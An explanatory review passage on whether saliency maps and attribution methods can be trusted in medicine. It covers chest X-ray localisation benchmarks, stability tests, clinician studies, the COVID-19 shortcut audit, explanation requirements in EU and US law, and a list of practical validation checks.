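The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels where a watermark might appear. At the same rate of growth, 20 pixels would take about 200 million. Nobody can search a whole photograph this way for a shortcut of unknown shape and location, so the user still needs a way to find candidates. A saliency map can supply them, as it did with the horse tag, and the user can then confirm or reject each one with only a few queries.

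## What do the failures mean for medicine and other high-stakes uses?

A radiologist may use a saliency map to find a tumour, or to decide whether to believe a network that reports one. A hospital may use maps to audit a network before buying it, and a bank may use attributions to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. These uses depend on different properties of a map, so a failure that rules out one use may hardly matter for another.

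| Use | What the map has to do | Failures that threaten it most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the abnormality | Mark the diseased area accurately | Coarse maps, unstable top pixels |
| Checking one prediction | Help the doctor notice when the network is wrong | Maps that ignore the last layers or change with noise and seeds |
| Auditing a model | Show what the network relies on, expected or not | Features without a visible outline, deliberately altered networks |
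| Justifying a decision | Give the reasons that decided it | Arbitrary baselines, different maps for identical predictions |

The same map can succeed at one use and fail at another. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a network may learn to diagnose the condition from the tube. A faithful map then marks the tube, which is useless for finding the disease but shows an auditor that the network relies on the treatment.

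### Finding the abnormality

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other has 14,863 images with boxes around areas of pneumonia.

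They trained Inception v3 only to predict whether an image showed the disease. They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to check whether the highest-scoring pixels in its saliency maps lay inside the marked areas. This measure is 1 if every diseased pixel ranks above every healthy one, and close to 0 for a random ranking when few pixels are diseased.

One comparison was a single fixed picture, used for every patient, that averaged the marked areas from the training and validation images. The other was a set of networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

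| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate it | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI, which applies integrated gradients to whole regions of the image, located the disease significantly better than a fixed picture made without using the patient's image.

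The networks that did best were trained on outlines or boxes, which take experts a long time to draw, while the classifiers were trained only on yes-or-no labels. Many teams use saliency maps to avoid drawing these annotations. Arun and colleagues nonetheless recommend a dedicated localisation network whenever the user wants the location.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how far saliency maps fall short of radiologists in locating findings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested, but its maps still overlapped with the first outlines 26.6% less on average than the second group's outlines did (revised to 24.0% in the published version).

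Results varied widely around this average. In the preprint, Grad-CAM did 56% better than the radiologists on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, but 76% worse on lung lesions. It did worst on small or irregular shapes. One likely reason is that its grid had only 14 by 14 cells, while the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide and high. Each cell therefore covered about 143 by 143 pixels, too coarse to outline a small nodule.

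Accurate classification did not guarantee a good map. The networks scored 0.969 out of 1 at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, but the brightest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

A map may match the radiologists' outlines poorly because the network relies on the wrong area and the map shows this correctly, because the network is sound but the map is wrong, or because both are at fault. Saporta and colleagues call it a "nightmare scenario" when a team rejects a sound network because of a bad map. Localisation scores can't distinguish between these causes, so they are evidence of how useful a map is for finding disease, not of how faithful it is to the network.

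### Does the map stay the same when the diagnosis does?

A doctor who uses a saliency map to check a prediction needs the map to depend on the network and to remain stable under changes unrelated to the patient. Arun and colleagues tested the first requirement by randomising the network, and their results seem to contradict those of 2018. Guided backpropagation passed on both image collections, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed on the pneumothorax images.

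The pass mark probably explains much of this. A method passed if its maps from the trained and the fully random network were less similar than its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. Chest X-rays all show ribs and lungs, so a method that copies the image produces similar maps for different patients, which makes the pass mark easy to reach. Noisy maps differ more between patients, so their pass mark is stricter. The test also randomised the whole network, and even critics of guided backpropagation accept that randomising the lower layers distorts its maps.

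XRAI located disease best but failed the randomisation test on both collections. It scores regions drawn from the image itself, so their borders can persist when the model's weights are random, as LIME's superpixels do. A method that locates disease well therefore still needs a randomisation test.

Arun and colleagues also trained Inception v3 twice on the same X-rays and compared the two networks' maps of the same patients. For pneumothorax, the average SSIM ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. When they compared Inception v3 with a network of a different design, no method averaged above 0.49.

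Two U-Nets, by contrast, produced nearly identical outputs, with an SSIM of 0.98. That score is probably inflated, because most of a U-Net's output is blank, which raises SSIM. The two classifiers may also rely on different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. But when a hospital updates its software, a patient's map could still change while the diagnosis stays the same.

More ordinary changes can have the same effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten methods on eight networks, using photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays of children. They lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle. They also ran an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2 on a 0–255 scale while keeping the predicted class. The table shows results for a ResNet-50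 that was 91% accurate on the unaltered skin photographs. The last two columns give the SSIM between the maps before and after the change. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Change | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Deliberate attack (100 images) | class kept | 0.53 | 0.62 |

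Compression and speckle also made the network much less accurate, so its maps should change to some degree. The result for lower contrast is more informative because accuracy barely changed. With lower contrast, Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50, but on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, its SSIM was only 0.58, although accuracy stayed at 93%. A method that is stable on one network may therefore be unstable on another.

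SmoothGrad's figures vary suspiciously little. A mild loss of contrast and an attack designed to disrupt the map both gave 0.62. The most likely explanation is that most of the difference comes from SmoothGrad's own random noise, which varies from run to run. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered photograph would test this, and any robustness test of a method that uses random samples needs this control.

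### Do maps improve doctors' decisions?

A stable map may mark the kidney in a scan that the network classifies as abnormal. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) concede in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a doctor still can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Single pixels have no meaning of their own, so the doctor has to guess which pattern mattered. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether maps help in practice.

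The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 37 of the studies it covered (72.5%) used attribution methods. Clinicians generally liked the maps. In one study with 97 participants, Grad-CAM received high ratings for trust and ease of understanding.

In one of the more rigorous studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% when they saw the network's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The review counts the map's additional 0.8 percentage points as no improvement. When the explanations led the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. Arun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which maps also did not improve clinicians' performance beyond what the prediction alone achieved.

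*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% while reading time fell by about 25%. But the maps always came second, so the radiologists may have been faster and more accurate partly because they had already seen the images. A heatmap over a tumour also shows what the network found, so isolating the value of the explanation would have required a group that saw the prediction without the map.

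Much of the danger arises when the network is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

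| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment tested suggestions, not maps, and its error rate was high, but it shows how strongly suggestions can influence people, an effect a map would have to counteract. An explanation may even strengthen that influence. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a summary of a 2020 talk, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they saw the formula behind a model's answers than when they saw no explanation.

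Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer when the network is confident, because Grad-CAM then matched the outlines better. The association was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings, and relying on confidence offers little protection when the network is confident but wrong. They conclude that saliency methods aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

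### Auditing a model before it reaches patients

Auditors have time to examine many images and can test whatever a map suggests. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give the clearest medical example in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had recently published for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like those teams, they took the positive and negative images from different sources, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The network could then use any consistent difference between the sources as a sign of COVID-19.

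The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause using expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image and the letters labelling the left or right side of the body. The letters differed in style between the two sources, and the edges reflected how the patients had been positioned.

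The team tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, this raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. In the positive image, it lowered the log-odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds in the negative image more than the letters did, and none lowered them more in the positive image. This is only one pair of images, but the control makes the result hard to dismiss. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its upper corners also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700.

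The maps worked here because letters and edges are visible objects in a definite place, but not all shortcuts are. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one known shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, the shortcut is available to any network trained on them. This method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It needs no saliency maps and can detect the kind of feature that maps missed in the experiments with blurred backgrounds. However, it can't find a shortcut that nobody thought of, or show whether a given network uses the shortcuts it does find.

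An auditor also has to consider that the developer may have altered the network to produce harmless-looking maps. Editing the image, for example by swapping the letters, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the map.

### Should validation come before explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual prediction, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to show that a system works. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody understands how they work. The three researchers still see a use for explanations in examining a model's overall behaviour, and Ghassemi recommended them for audits in her talk.

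*Beware explanations from AI in health care* also warns regulators against accepting explanations of a black-box model that a separate method produces afterwards. Regulators who require an explanation for such a model currently have to accept one of this kind.

Cinà and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Developers can discard a model before a trial if an explanation shows that it relies on something clinically implausible. They also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail.

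The case for using attributions is stronger for tabular data than for images. If an attribution method gives high scores to a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor knows what these features mean and can judge whether they are plausible reasons for the prediction. But the scores may not reflect how the model actually made the prediction.

The COVID-19 case supports parts of both arguments. Validation on outside data revealed a problem, as Ghassemi and her co-authors would expect, but it could not identify the cause, and it can miss shortcuts that also work on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still perform well on the outside data. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical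 use, but their evidence more directly supports requiring a search for shortcuts, with saliency maps as one way to find possible ones.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* observes that people often turn to explanations to restore confidence after a model proves unstable or unfair in use. If the explanation is also unreliable, it adds a second source of uncertainty.

### What the law requires

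According to a survey that Chaszczewicz cites, clinicians see explanations as a way to justify their decisions. People affected by a decision may also have a legal right to reasons, but the main rules in Europe and the United States do not require a particular explanation method.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for credit scoring and for the triage of emergency patients. A network that reads X-rays normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86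 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason.

Other articles of the EU AI Act require that users of high-risk systems can interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties on AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Organisations can find the dates that apply to them in the amended text.

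EU data protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that providing a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. An organisation can work this out by changing the data and rerunning the model, without any attribution method.

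In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice themselves. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to such software doesn't avoid regulation.

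US credit law is the most specific. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender using a scoring system may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or only for those who barely passed.

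The average used as the baseline can change the main reason given for the same score. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for the age of their accounts. If applicants who barely passed averaged 30 and 15, the shortfalls are 10 and 5, and payment history is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 35 and 30, the shortfalls are 15 and 20, and the main reason is the age of the accounts.

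None of these texts calls for a saliency map, and a map alone would seldom meet their requirements. For example, *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* lists several questions that an explanation may have to answer, including which factors mattered most and which were decisive. An attribution can rank factors, but the ranking doesn't show whether changing a factor's value would have reversed the decision.

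### Checks before anyone relies on a map

The experiments justify the following checks. Which of them are necessary depends on the use.

1. **Compare the map with a fixed picture.** Seven of the eight methods that Arun and colleagues tested failed to beat an average of earlier patients' marked areas. If the purpose is to find disease, also compare the map with a network trained for that task.
2. **Randomise the last layers and ask for another class.** As Nie, Sixt and their colleagues found, guided backpropagation and the positive-only rules hardly respond to either change.
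3. **Make the map again.** Use a new random seed first, then a slightly different contrast. The seed alone noticeably changed the LIME maps that Bansal and colleagues made. Any effect of contrast has to exceed this kind of variation before it counts.
4. **Write down the baseline and the preprocessing.** Integrated gradients maps can depend on both, as Kindermans and colleagues found.
5. **Plant a known shortcut.** Train one copy of the network to depend on a hospital tag and another to ignore it, then compare their maps. The comparison matters because maps of normal networks also marked the tag in the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.
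6. **Edit the image to confirm what the map suggests.** Compare the effect with that of random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did, in case any edit of that size would change the output.
7. **Test shortcuts that maps can't show.** Sharpness and contrast have no outline, and the COVIDx dataset contained both. Patient sex and beam direction can survive a test at another hospital, so developers should check performance within each group separately.
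8. **Test the map with the people who will use it.** The study of neurosurgeons could separate the map's effect from the prediction's because it measured accuracy with each. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The test should include cases in which the network is wrong, since these were the cases in which even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right less than half the time.
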